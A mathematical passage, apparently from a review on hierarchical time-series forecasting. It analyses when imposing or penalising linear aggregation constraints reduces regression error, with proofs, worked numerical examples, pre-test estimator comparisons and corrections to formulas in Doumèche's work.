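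Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the general risk, and let $\hat\theta_C$ minimise the same risk with $\lambda\lVert C\theta\rVert^2$ added. With

$$A = \sum_j \Phi_{t_j}^\top\Lambda^\top\Lambda\,\Phi_{t_j} + nM^\top M \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = \sum_j \Phi_{t_j}^\top\Lambda^\top\Lambda\, Y_{t_j},$$

the two solutions are

$$\hat\theta = A^{-1}b, \qquad \hat\theta_C = (A + n\lambda C^\top C)^{-1}b .$$

The proof begins by writing the truth in a form that resembles the constrained solution. Because $C\theta^\star = 0$, adding $n\lambda C^\top C$ to $A$ makes no difference when the matrix multiplies $\theta^\star$. Hence $(A + n\lambda C^\top C)\theta^\star = A\theta^\star$, and

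$$\theta^\star = (A + n\lambda C^\top C)^{-1}A\theta^\star .$$

Subtracting each solution from the truth gives

$$\theta^\star - \hat\theta = A^{-1}(A\theta^\star - b), \qquad \theta^\star - \hat\theta_C = (A + n\lambda C^\top C)^{-1}(A\theta^\star - b) .$$

The errors of the two fits contain the same vector $A\theta^\star - b$, and the noise enters only through it. The errors differ only in the matrices that multiply this vector.

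To compare them, let $A^{1/2}$ be the symmetric square root of $A$ and define $u = A^{1/2}(\theta^\star - \hat\theta)$. Then

$$A^{1/2}(\theta^\star - \hat\theta_C) = (I + B)^{-1}u, \qquad B = n\lambda\, A^{-1/2}C^\top C A^{-1/2} .$$

The matrix $B$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Along each of its eigenvectors, the constraint divides the error by one plus the eigenvalue, a number that is at least one. No component of the error can grow, so

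$$\lVert A^{1/2}(\theta^\star - \hat\theta_C)\rVert^2 \le \lVert A^{1/2}(\theta^\star - \hat\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

Expanding the squares and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\lVert \Lambda(f_{\theta^\star} - f_{\hat\theta_C})(X_{t_j})\rVert^2 + \lVert M(\theta^\star - \hat\theta_C)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j\lVert \Lambda(f_{\theta^\star} - f_{\hat\theta})(X_{t_j})\rVert^2 + \lVert M(\theta^\star - \hat\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

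The eigenvalues of $B$ grow in proportion to the penalty weight $\lambda$, so the error never increases as $\lambda$ rises. When the relation is exactly true, the exact constraint is therefore at least as good as any penalty by this measure of error.

With an exact constraint, the reduction in squared error follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The constrained fit is the projection of the free fit onto the set of coefficients that satisfy the relation, and the true coefficients lie in that set. If the true values are 100, 60 and 40 in the example whose free estimates were 105, 60 and 36, the free estimates have errors of 5, 0 and −4, whose squares sum to 41. The constrained estimates of 102, 63 and 39 have errors of 2, 3 and −1, whose squares sum to 14. The difference of 27 is the squared distance between the two sets of estimates, so the forecaster can calculate the improvement without knowing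 the true values, provided that the relation holds.

### The limits of the guarantee

The inequality printed in the proposition omits $\Lambda$, but the proof establishes it only with $\Lambda$. Doumèche repeats the omission in his thesis. The two versions agree when $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix, but the printed one is false in general.

A small change to the example shows this. Let the truth again be 100, 60 and 40, let the free estimates be 100, 63 and 40, and let $\Lambda$ weight squared errors in the total a quarter as much as those in the parts. Apart from a negligible ridge term, there is no other penalty. The gap is −3, and the exact constraint closes it mostly by raising the total, which gives estimates of 102, 62.5 and 39.5. The weighted squared error falls from 9 to 7.5, as proved, but the unweighted squared error rises from 9 to 10.5. The correction matters for hierarchies,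 where Doumèche and colleagues use $\Lambda$ to give some levels more weight than others.

Reconciliation has the same limit. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) shows that an orthogonal projection onto the coherent forecasts does not raise the total squared error in any realisation. Other projections can multiply it by a factor of up to the square of the projection matrix's largest singular value. In the example just given, that bound allows a 50% increase.

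Even when $\Lambda$ is the identity, the guarantee covers only the total error. In the 105/60/36 example, the constraint reduces the total squared error by two thirds, but the first part's error rises from 0 to 3. A regional team that uses only this forecast is worse off because the estimates of the other two series were wrong. If the three errors are independent and normal with equal variance, the constraint reduces the variance of each estimate by a third, but it makes the first part's estimate worse in about 39% of samples. For reconciliation, Wickramasuriya proves that MinT lowers or leaves unchanged the mean squared error of every individual series. This result also concerns averages, and it requires unbiased base forecasts and the correct error covariance.

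The inequality also concerns the sum of the forecast error and $\lVert M(\theta^\star - \hat\theta)\rVert^2$, so if $M$ contains a heavy penalty, the forecast error could rise while the sum falls. It covers the forecast error only at the observed feature values and guarantees nothing at new ones. Doumèche and colleagues note that, under further assumptions, the error at the observed points converges to the expected error at new ones, but they do not establish how fast it converges.

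The most restrictive assumption is that the model contains the truth and that the truth satisfies the relation exactly. The second part is in doubt when the relation is a guess.

### When the relation is false

The effect of a false relation is easiest to see with a single contrast, for example the difference between the temperature coefficients of two cities. Let its true value be $\delta$, and let the free regression give an unbiased estimate $\hat d$ with variance $v$. The relation claims that $\delta = 0$. A penalised fit minimises

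$$(d - \hat d)^2 + \lambda d^2 ,$$

and its solution is $d = k\hat d$ with $k = 1/(1+\lambda)$. On average this equals $k\delta$, so the squared bias is $(1-k)^2\delta^2$. The variance is $k^2v$, and the mean squared error is

$$k^2 v + (1-k)^2\delta^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $k = \delta^2/(\delta^2 + v)$, or

$$\lambda = \frac{v}{\delta^2} .$$

The error at this weight is $v\delta^2/(v+\delta^2)$, which is below $v$ for every $\delta$, so some penalty always has a lower error than the free fit, however false the relation is. The exact constraint sets $k = 0$ and has error $\delta^2$, which is lower than the free fit's only if $\delta^2 < v$.

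To find which other weights help, require the error to be below $v$ and multiply by $(1+\lambda)^2$. This gives $v + \lambda^2\delta^2 < v(1+\lambda)^2$, which simplifies to

$$\lambda(\delta^2 - v) < 2v .$$

If $\delta^2 \le v$, every positive weight satisfies this. If $\delta^2 > v$, a penalty helps only for $\lambda < 2v/(\delta^2 - v)$.

Here are the errors for $v = 1$:

| Penalty weight λ | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
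|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free fit) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 |
| Exact constraint | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

When $\delta = 2$, the exact constraint quadruples the error of the free fit, while the best penalty, at $\lambda = 0.25$, reduces it by a fifth. Any weight above two thirds gives a larger error than the free fit. Too large a weight on a false relation therefore does much more damage than too small a one. Using no penalty misses a reduction of 0.2, whereas $\lambda = 4$ adds 1.6 to the error.

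In a full regression with independent noise and no other penalty, the same formulas hold with $n\lambda v/\sigma^2$ in place of $\lambda$. The best penalty weight is then $\sigma^2/(n\delta^2)$, where $\delta^2$ is the squared violation. Mixed estimation gives a relation with prior variance $\tau^2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$, which is the same expression with $\tau^2$ in place of $\delta^2$.

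More data makes a false relation less useful, because $v$ shrinks while $\delta$ stays the same. If $v = 4/n$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the exact constraint reduces error only when there are fewer than 100 observations. With 400, it has four times the error of the free fit, while the best penalty still has 20% less error than the free fit. Sharing autoregressive weights across series involves the same trade-off, because pooling biases each series' estimated weights towards those of the others.

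Since $\delta$ is unknown, the forecaster cannot compute the best weight. The square of the estimated contrast, $\hat d^2$, overstates $\delta^2$ by $v$ on average. Subtracting $v$ removes this bias, but with one contrast the result is so noisy that it is often negative, even when $\delta$ equals the standard error of $\hat d$.

### Conditions for several relations

With $q$ relations the violation is a vector, $\delta = R\theta^\star - r$. Let $V = R(X^\top X)^{-1}R^\top$, so that $\sigma^2V$ is the covariance matrix of the estimated violations. One number summarises how false the relations are compared with the noise:

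$$D^2 = \frac{\delta^\top V^{-1}\delta}{\sigma^2} .$$

For a single relation this is $\delta^2/v$.

Bock, Yancey and Judge (1972), in *Properties of Some Preliminary Test Estimators in Regression*, give the mean squared error matrix of restricted least squares. Subtracting it from that of the free estimator leaves

$$G(\sigma^2V - \delta\delta^\top)G^\top, \qquad G = (X^\top X)^{-1}R^\top V^{-1} .$$

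The term with $\sigma^2V$ is the variance the restrictions remove, and the term with $\delta\delta^\top$ is the squared bias they add. How small $D^2$ must be depends on which errors the forecaster wants to reduce.

Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace asked in 1968 when the restricted estimator is at least as good for every linear combination of the coefficients, and so for a forecast at any feature values. This requires the matrix above to have no negative eigenvalue, which is the case exactly when

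$$D^2 \le 1 .$$

This is a demanding condition, because the bound stays at 1 however many relations the forecaster imposes. Wallace (1972), in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, proposed criteria based on average squared distance. If the aim is to reduce the average squared error of the forecasts at the observed feature values, the gain from the restrictions is $\sigma^2(q - D^2)/n$. They therefore help exactly when

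$$D^2 \le q .$$

When the relations are true, $D^2 = 0$ and the gain is the $\sigma^2q/n$ found earlier.

For one relation the two conditions coincide, and both reduce to $\delta^2 \le v$. For several relations they can disagree, which matters when the forecasts will be added up. Suppose a forecaster fixes ten regional coefficients at values from an older study. The free estimates are independent with variance 1, and each fixed value is 0.71 too low, so each squared bias is 0.5. Then $D^2 = 5$, and the average condition holds because 5 is less than 10. Fixing the coefficients halves the mean squared error in each region, so the regional forecasts improve. But the biases all have the same sign, so the sum of the ten coefficients is 7.1 too low. Its mean squared error rises from 10 to 50, which makes the national forecast much worse.

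Wallace's other criterion concerns the distance between the estimated and true coefficients, without weighting by the features. Yancey, Judge and Bock (1973), in *Wallace's Weak Mean Square Error Criterion for Testing Linear Restrictions in Regression*, sharpened his sufficient condition and identified a range of $D^2$ in which either estimator may be better. Take two coefficients with independent estimates, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.1, and restrict both to zero. The restrictions always help if $D^2$ is below 1.1 and always hurt if it is above 11. In between, the outcome depends on which restriction is false. At $D^2 = 5$, the restricted fit has a squared error of 0.5 if only the precisely estimated coefficient violates its restriction and 5 if only the imprecisely estimated one does, compared with 1.1 for the free fit.

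### The cost of testing first

The usual F-test is poorly suited to deciding whether to impose a relation, because it tests whether $\delta$ is exactly zero, and a false relation can still reduce the error. Wallace objected that the test does not account for the trade-off between bias and variance, and proposed testing whether the violation is small enough for the restriction to help. For one relation with known noise variance, the usual 5% test rejects when the estimated violation exceeds 1.96 standard errors, while a 5% test of $D^2 \le 1$ rejects only above about 2.65.

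Using either test to choose between the fits is a two-stage procedure, whose error differs from that of either fit. The resulting pre-test estimator equals the restricted estimate when the test accepts the relation and the free estimate when it rejects. Bock and colleagues derived the estimator's risk (expected squared error). The risk is lower than the free fit's when the relation is true. It rises above the free fit's risk as the violation grows, then falls back towards it when the violation is very large.

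For one contrast with $v = 1$ and the usual 5% test, the mean squared errors are:

| True violation δ | Free fit | Exact constraint | Test, then choose | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.44 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

At $\delta = 1$ the free and constrained fits are equally good, yet choosing between them by a test is worse than always using either. The test rejects the constraint mainly when noise has pushed the estimate away from zero, so it disproportionately keeps free estimates that overshoot. At $\delta = 2$ the test accepts the false relation 48% of the time, and each acceptance gives a squared error of 4. The pre-test estimator becomes worse than the free fit once $\delta^2$ exceeds about $0.7v$, a lower threshold than for the exact constraint. When the features make all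 the restricted directions equally precise, Bock and colleagues place this crossover between $D^2 = q/2$ and $D^2 = q$.

Changing the significance level shifts the problem without removing it. A lower level makes the test accept the constraint more often, which brings the procedure closer to the exact constraint, while a higher level brings it closer to the unconstrained fit.

Choosing the best penalty in the table requires knowing $\delta$. In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) looked for a procedure that does well when $\delta$ is unknown. They minimise the largest percentage by which the procedure's error can exceed that of an oracle that knows a bound on the bias of the restricted estimate. In one example, the effect of an additional newspaper on voter turnout, the unrestricted estimate is 0.43 percentage points (standard error 0.14) and the restricted estimate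 is 0.26 (standard error 0.09). At a moderate bias, the pre-test estimator's mean squared error is 75% above that of the unrestricted estimator and 118% above the oracle's.

Their simplest alternative moves the unrestricted estimate towards the restricted one by at most a fixed amount, here 0.64 standard errors of the difference between them. The two estimates are 1.6 such standard errors apart, so the usual test would not reject the restriction and the final estimate would be 0.26. The alternative gives about 0.36. The alternative's mean squared error is never more than 46% above the oracle's. If the restriction is true, its error is about 40% below that of the unrestricted estimator.

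A squared penalty shrinks the contrast by a constant proportion, so its bias grows without bound as $\delta$ grows, whereas the fixed limit in this method gives some protection against a badly false relation. However, the method corresponds to a penalty on the absolute violation, for which the closed formula for the general risk does not hold. Its error is also somewhat higher than that of the unrestricted estimator when the bias is large. For a single normally distributed estimate, any method that has a lower mean squared error than the unrestricted estimator at some values of the bias must have a higher one at others.

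### Dependent observations

Proposition A.3 holds unchanged for dependent data, since it makes no assumption about the noise. The results on averages do not carry over directly, because the features of an autoregression contain past noise. Least squares is therefore only approximately unbiased, and only in long samples, even when the restriction is true. If the noise is autocorrelated, the bias can persist however long the sample is.

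Correlation in the noise also changes $v$. Suppose the contrast is the difference between the average loads of two cities, and the noise in this difference has a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive days. In a long sample, the variance of the estimated difference is nine times what the formula for independent noise gives. A relation can therefore be considerably further from true and still reduce the error. A forecaster who uses that formula will reject useful relations too often and penalise violations too lightly.

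The conditions on $D^2$ carry over to correlated noise if the forecaster uses the actual covariance of the estimated violations. *Weaker MSE criteria and tests for linear restrictions in regression models* (McElroy, 1977) makes this extension for large samples in which the forecaster can estimate the noise covariance consistently.

Recent work derives the same trade-off for autoregressions directly. *Identification, estimation, and robust inference of structural autoregressions for multidimensional data* (2026) considers violations that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the length of the series. This keeps the bias comparable in size to the sampling noise; with a fixed violation, the bias would eventually dominate. In the limit, the scaled error of the restricted estimator is

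$$P_W Z - (I - P_W)d .$$

Here $Z$ is the sampling noise of the free estimator, $d$ is the scaled departure from the restriction, and $P_W$ projects onto the directions that the restriction allows. The restriction replaces the noise in the other directions with a bias, as it does with a single contrast. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) applies similar limits to vector autoregressions, which forecast several series from the past values of all of them. One restriction it studies sets the coefficients on the longest lags to zero.

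A true restriction can also bring almost no benefit. *Consistent intercept estimation and inference for unit-root INAR(2) processes* (2026) studies autoregressions for count data in which shocks have permanent effects, so one combination of the coefficients equals 1. Imposing this restriction leaves the large-sample distribution of the other estimates unchanged to first order. The unrestricted regression already estimates that combination with an error of order $1/n$, much smaller than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the restriction adds little information.

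In models that can represent almost any smooth function, a true relation can do more than remove a few coefficients. Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, study penalised empirical risk minimisation for a system whose next state depends on its current one. The penalty measures how far the fitted function departs from a known linear differential equation. For a suitable penalty weight and a long enough series, their bound on the squared error has the form

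$$C_{\text{slow}}\,\frac{(\text{violation by the true function})^a}{T^{d}} + C_{\text{fast}}\,\frac{\text{noise level}}{T}, \qquad d < 1 ,$$

with some positive power $a$. If the true function satisfies the equation, the slow term disappears and the error falls as fast as $1/T$, the rate for independent data. For a function of one variable with two derivatives, the slow rate has $d = 0.8$. At $T = 10{,}000$ the two rates then differ by a factor of about 6, leaving constants aside.

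Dependence still affects how much data the forecaster needs before the fast rate applies. The theorem also requires noise that past values cannot predict, a true function inside the model class, and dependence that does not strengthen as the series lengthens. It supports the general idea of penalising departures from a true linear relation, but it gives no rate for hierarchical forecasts because it covers differential equations, not sums across series.

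### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, such as a change in how demand responds to temperature. Proposition A.3 still holds after a break, because its proof requires only that $C\theta^\star = 0$, not that $\theta^\star$ generated the training data. The constrained fit is therefore at least as close as the free one to every set of coefficients that satisfies the relation, including those that apply after the break.

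The constrained forecast can still be far from the true values. If the true values in the 105/60/36 example change to 200, 100 and 100 after the forecaster has fitted the model, the constraint still lowers the total squared error by exactly 27, but only from 14,721 to 14,694. An aggregation constraint can correct only the part of the error that violates the sum, so forecasts from an out-of-date model can satisfy the constraint exactly and still be wrong.

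A load-forecasting benchmark in Doumèche illustrates how much a real break can increase error. An additive model was trained on data up to the start of 2020. Its average absolute error in early 2021, when demand behaved differently, was 2.3 times its error in the first two months of 2020. Letting the model's effects change over time reduced the 2021 error by 73%. The two test periods lasted only one and two months, but this reduction is far larger than imposing a few linear relations usually achieves.

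When a relation is only a guess, a break can also change $\delta$. A penalty weight of 4 is ideal for $\delta = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, where it reduces the error from 1 to 0.2. If the two cities then diverge until $\delta = 2$, and the forecaster refits the model on new data with the old weight, the error is 2.6, compared with 1 for a free fit to the same data.

A break can also make a doubtful relation more useful, because it reduces the amount of relevant data. If $v = 4/n$ and $\delta = 0.2$, a forecaster with 1,000 observations should not impose the relation exactly, since $v = 0.004$ is well below $\delta^2 = 0.04$. If a break makes all but the last 50 observations irrelevant, $v$ rises to 0.08, and imposing the relation exactly gives half the error of the free fit, provided the break has not driven the two cities further apart.

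## When the constraint already holds and imposing it changes nothing

If a forecaster regresses every series on the same predictors over the same observations, the least-squares forecasts already satisfy the aggregation constraint. Imposing the constraint exactly or penalising incoherence then leaves the fit unchanged. This is true of the load models with one shared feature, used earlier to show how to impose $\theta_3 = \theta_1 + \theta_2$, if the forecaster fits all three to the same days.

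### Why least-squares forecasts add up

Let $X$ hold the common predictors, with one row per observation, and let the vectors $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ hold the observed values of the two parts. Least squares turns each of them into fitted values by multiplying it by the same matrix,

$$H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

This matrix depends on the predictors and not on the series being forecast. The fitted values of the total are therefore

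$$H(Y_1 + Y_2) = HY_1 + HY_2 ,$$

which is the sum of the fitted values of the parts. The same goes for new predictor values $x_0$. The forecast is $x_0^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$, a weighted sum of past observations, and the weights are the same for every series.

Take a single predictor $x = (1, 2, 3)$ and no intercept. The parts are $(1, 3, 4)$ and $(2, 2, 5)$, so the total is $(3, 5, 9)$. Each slope is $x \cdot Y$ divided by $x \cdot x = 14$, and

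$$\frac{19}{14} + \frac{21}{14} = \frac{40}{14} .$$

At $x = 4$ the forecasts are 5.43 and 6.00 for the parts and 11.43 for the total. Modelling only the total and the first part, then subtracting, also gives 6.00 for the second.

Suppose we now add the penalty $\lambda(\theta_3 - \theta_1 - \theta_2)^2$. The free fit already minimises the squared errors and makes the penalty zero, so it minimises their sum for every $\lambda$. If we tuned $\lambda$ on validation data, the validation error would be the same for every value, which would not be evidence against the constraint.

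The earlier result that true relations reduce the error in proportion to their number does not apply here, because it assumed independent noise. The noise in the total is now exactly the sum of the noise in the parts, so the error in the total's slope is also the sum of the errors in the parts' slopes. The estimated violation therefore has no variance for the constraint to remove. In the 105/60/36 example, the three estimates could disagree because they came from separate samples.

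### Budgets and market shares

Econometricians encountered this property in models that divide a fixed amount among several uses, such as a household's budget among goods. Giles (2013), in *Allocation Models*, proves the general case, in which the series sum to a known combination of the predictors, $X\theta_0$. Applying least squares to that sum gives $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X\theta_0 = \theta_0$, so the coefficients of the separate equations sum to $\theta_0$. If each equation explains spending on one good by total spending and other variables, the coefficients on total spending sum to one and the coefficients on each other variable sum to zero.

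Giles checks this by regressing the market shares of six web browsers between 2004 and 2007 on an intercept and the shares of five operating systems. The six intercepts sum to 1 to six decimal places, and the coefficients on Windows XP sum to about $10^{-13}$, which is zero up to rounding error. The predicted shares sum to 1 throughout the sample.

The same holds for the Paris charging stations. If the forecaster fits all four plug counts by least squares with the same features and an intercept, the forecasts sum to 3 without the need to eliminate any coefficients. The intercept is essential because the features alone may be unable to reproduce the constant 3.

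In *Estimation and Inference for Linear Models* (1968), McGuire and colleagues pointed out that the constraint in such systems restricts the explanatory variables and the residuals as well as the coefficients. For example, if a local temperature appears only in the northern equation, its coefficient must be zero for the forecasts to add up at every temperature.

### Ridge with one common penalty

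Denton (1978), in *Single-equation estimators and aggregation restrictions*, showed that this property extends beyond least squares. When every equation has the same regressors, a much wider class of single-equation methods, including ridge regression and instrumental variables, satisfies aggregation restrictions under certain conditions.

For ridge, the argument about $H$ carries over almost unchanged. Adding $k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors gives the coefficients $(X^\top X + kI)^{-1}X^\top Y$, which are again a fixed matrix times the data. With $k = 2$ for all three series in the example, every denominator rises from 14 to 16:

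$$\frac{19}{16} + \frac{21}{16} = \frac{40}{16} = 2.50 .$$

If the forecaster applies ridge to the parts and leaves the total unpenalised, the slopes of the parts still sum to 2.50, but the total has slope $40/14 = 2.86$. The forecasts are incoherent, so a penalty on incoherence changes the fit.

*Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) proves the ridge result for penalties that are heavier on some predictors than on others, provided that every series gets the same penalties. It also shows that the forecasts still add up if the forecaster divides each series by its own standard deviation before fitting and then converts the forecasts back to the original units.

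Using the same penalty for every series does not guarantee that the constraint holds when the series sum to something other than zero or another fitted series. Suppose the predictor in the example is the total itself, $(3, 5, 9)$, as in a budget model. Least squares gives slopes of $54/115$ and $61/115$, which sum to one. Ridge with $k = 2$ gives $54/117$ and $61/117$, so the predicted parts add up to only 98.3% of the known total. Leaving the coefficient on total spending unpenalised fixes this. For the charging stations, the corresponding coefficient is the intercept.

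### Why reweighting the series changes nothing

With common predictors and no other penalty, the error weights in the matrix $\Lambda$ have no effect on the estimates.

To see this, let $Y$ now have one column per series, let $\Theta$ hold the coefficients in the same arrangement, and write $W = \Lambda^\top\Lambda$. Setting the gradient of the weighted squared error to zero gives

$$X^\top(Y - X\Theta)W = 0 .$$

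If $W$ is invertible, multiplying on the right by $W^{-1}$ leaves $X^\top(Y - X\Theta) = 0$, the ordinary least-squares equations for each series separately. The weights matter only for trade-offs between series, and there are none here because each series can reach its smallest error without increasing another's.

The result also holds if the forecaster fits coefficients only for the parts and adds the error of their sum to the loss. The slopes $19/14$ and $21/14$ minimise the errors of the two parts, and their sum minimises the error of the total. Weighting the total's error a hundred times as heavily therefore changes neither slope.

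*Prediction of hierarchical time series using structured regularization* (Shiratori, Kobayashi and Takano, 2020) proposes a loss of this kind, with an extra term for errors at the upper levels. It illustrates the notation with a linear model that predicts each bottom-level series from the previous values of all of them. The extra term has no effect on that model, but the paper's experiments use neural networks, to which this argument does not apply.

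The result that weighted and unweighted fits are equal dates back to work on seemingly unrelated regressions, a set of equations linked only through correlated noise. The efficient method for these equations is generalised least squares, which weights the errors by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. The textbook chapter *Systems of Regression Equations* credits Zellner's 1962 paper and a later one by Dwivedi and Srivastava with the observation that generalised least squares reduces to separate least-squares regressions when every equation has the same predictors.

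For a complete hierarchy, the noise covariance matrix has no inverse because the noise in the total is the sum of the noise in the parts. Analysts usually drop one equation, fit the rest and recover the missing coefficients from the constraint. Powell, in *Aitken Estimators as a Tool in Allocating Predetermined Aggregates*, lets the analyst drop any one component. When every equation has the same predictors, the choice doesn't affect the estimates, and Giles notes that they equal those from separate regressions.

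When the predictors differ, weighting can matter a lot. The textbook chapter fits production equations for nine regions of the United States, each with its own capital, employment and unemployment figures. Generalised least squares roughly halves many of the standard errors for private capital and employment. The true gain is probably smaller, because there are only 17 annual observations and the covariance matrix is estimated.

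A ridge penalty can also make the weights matter. Suppose the forecaster penalises the slopes of the two parts with $k = 2$ and adds the total's squared error to the loss with weight one. The slopes then sum to $120/44 = 2.73$, compared with 2.50 when the loss contains only the parts. The extra error term makes the penalty weaker relative to the squared error in the direction that changes the total. The sum returns to 2.50 if the forecaster also penalises the total's slope, with the same $k$ and the same weight as the total's error.

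Rønlev-Knudsen, Madsen and Møller (2026), in *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models*, give the general form of this condition. Their solution does not depend on the weights across series, as long as the ridge penalty uses the same weights. The forecaster can give recent observations more weight than old ones, provided that the weights over time are the same for every series. The forecaster can also shrink the coefficients towards a target other than zero, and the forecasts still add up if the target coefficients do.

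Common predictors also make the computation much smaller. For 415 series with 24 common predictors, the forecaster solves one system with a 24-by-24 matrix for all the series, whereas the stacked form has 9,960 coefficients.

These results hold only for relations that the data satisfy by definition. In the example, the slopes of the parts are 1.36 and 1.50, so requiring them to be equal changes the fit. The weights then matter too, because the common slope is 1.43 if both parts count equally and 1.47 if the second counts four times as much. If average French temperature were the only predictor of all three loads, imposing the identity between the loads would change nothing, but the assumption of Doumèche and colleagues that north and south respond alike would still affect the estimates.

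### What makes the constraint matter

The most common departure is to predict each series from its own past. In the example, regressing each series on its own previous value gives slopes of 1.50 and 1.75 for the parts and 1.76 for the total. The forecasts for the parts are 6 and 8.75, which sum to 14.75, but the forecast for the total is 15.88. If all three series are instead predicted from the previous total, the slopes are $29/34$, $31/34$ and $60/34$, and the forecasts for the parts sum to the forecast for the total.

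But giving every series the same predictors is not always a good way to get coherence. In the earlier simulation by Doumèche and colleagues, each part depends on its own 20 features. Regressing both parts on all 40 features would make the forecasts coherent automatically, but it would roughly triple the estimation error at new feature values. In the Australian tourism data, 24 monthly lags of all 304 bottom-level series make 7,296 predictors, but there are only 216 months. Least squares then has no unique solution, so the forecaster needs either a penalty or a smaller set of predictors for each series.

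Tuning each series separately can also break coherence, and this is easier to overlook. Cross-validating the ridge penalty for each series usually gives different values, and the forecasts then don't add up even though the predictors are identical. Shiratori and colleagues list moving averages and exponential smoothing among the methods that give coherent forecasts, but these too require the same window or smoothing parameter throughout the hierarchy.

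Variable selection breaks the property even with one common penalty. The lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, sets small ones to exactly zero. With one predictor, minimising half the sum of squared errors plus $\kappa|\theta|$ replaces $x \cdot Y$ by $x \cdot Y - \kappa$ when $x \cdot Y$ is larger than $\kappa$, and otherwise gives a slope of zero. At $\kappa = 20$ the slopes of the parts are 0 and $1/14$, which add up to $1/14$, while the total has a slope of $20/14$.

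Nguyen and colleagues prove that the multivariate lasso satisfies the aggregation constraint without having it imposed. For each predictor, it penalises the length of the vector of that predictor's coefficients across all series, so the predictor enters every equation or none. Any component of the coefficients that broke the sums would increase both the squared error and the penalty, so the minimiser has none.

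Unequal samples matter because $H$ then differs between series. If the last value of the second part is missing, that part's slope falls from 1.50 to 1.20, and the slopes of the parts sum to 2.56 instead of 2.86. The constraint then supplies information that the separate regressions do not use. The total was 9 and the first part was 4, so the missing value must be 5.

Taking logarithms makes forecasts incoherent because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. If an intercept-only model is fitted to logged data, its forecast, converted back to the original scale, is the geometric mean. The arithmetic means of the two parts add up to that of the total, but their geometric means, 2.29 and 2.71, sum to 5.00, while the geometric mean of the total is 5.13.

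The constraint still holds without being imposed when the features are nonlinear, such as sines and cosines of temperature, if every series uses the same ones. This fails when the model is nonlinear in its coefficients, because the fitted values are then generally no longer a fixed matrix times the data. Weighting can also matter again. *Seemingly Unrelated Nonlinear Regressions* (Gallant, 1975) gives conditions under which estimating such equations jointly is more efficient in large samples than fitting each one separately.

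Several of these departures can occur together. Ashouri, Hyndman and Shmueli (2019), in *Fast Forecast Reconciliation Using Linear Models*, combine forecasting and reconciliation in one linear step and test it on Australian tourism and daily Wikipedia page views. They report that it is about as accurate as reconciling exponential smoothing or ARIMA forecasts, and much faster. Reconciliation would be redundant if every series had the same trend and calendar variables over the same dates. But the method allows external data, missing values and model selection, any of which can make the predictors or samples differ between series.

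The choice of predictors also complicates the evidence that reconciliation improves accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that almost all experiments start from base forecasts that use only each series' own history. Reconciling these forecasts imposes a true relation, but it also adds information from the other series' histories to each forecast. Comparing accuracy before and after reconciliation therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from the constraint and how much from the added information.

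## Building additivity into the training loss

In most hierarchies the series have different predictors, so building the aggregation constraint into the training loss changes the fit. Forecasters use two losses for this. With the first, they model only the bottom-level series, sum those forecasts to get every total, and include the errors of both the totals and the bottom-level forecasts in the loss. With the second, they give every series its own model, including the totals, and penalise the gap between each total's forecast and the sum of its parts' forecasts. Doumèche calls the resulting estimators WeaKL-BU (bottom-up) and WeaKL-G (global).

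### Modelling only the bottom level

Let $Y_{b,t}$ hold the bottom-level series and $\Phi_t\theta$ their forecasts. The forecasts for all levels are then $S\Phi_t\theta$, and WeaKL-BU minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lVert \Lambda\left(S\Phi_{t_j}\theta - Y_{t_j}\right)\right\rVert^2 + \lVert M\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is diagonal, with one positive weight per series. The forecasts are coherent for every $\theta$, because the forecaster obtains the totals by summing. If the weights of all the totals were zero, this would be ordinary bottom-up forecasting, in which each bottom-level series is fitted without regard to the totals.

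The loss is the general risk with $S\Phi_t$ in place of $\Phi_t$. Making the same substitution in the general solution gives

$$\hat\theta = \left(\sum_j \Phi_{t_j}^\top S^\top\Lambda^\top\Lambda S\,\Phi_{t_j} + nM^\top M\right)^{-1}\sum_j \Phi_{t_j}^\top S^\top\Lambda^\top\Lambda\, Y_{t_j} .$$

The formula printed by Doumèche and colleagues, and again in Doumèche's thesis, is missing the factor $S^\top$ in the last sum. It cannot be evaluated as printed because the matrix sizes do not match: in the Australian tourism data, $\Phi_t^\top$ has 304 columns, but $\Lambda^\top\Lambda Y_t$ has 415 entries. The reported results therefore presumably come from code that uses the correct formula. The formula for a third estimator, WeaKL-T, which adds a penalty on differences between the coefficients of similar series, is missing the same factor and needs the same correction.

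The missing factor carries the observations of each total into the equations for its parts. Take the earlier example with parts $(1, 3, 4)$ and $(2, 2, 5)$, and predict each part as a multiple of its own previous value. With equal weights and no penalty, the equations for the two slopes are

$$20a_1 + 8a_2 = 15 + 32, \qquad 8a_1 + 16a_2 = 14 + 28 .$$

The 15 and 14 come from the parts' data, and the 32 and 28 from the total's data. The slopes are 1.63 and 1.81, compared with 1.50 and 1.75 when each part is fitted alone.

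### Modelling every series and penalising the gap

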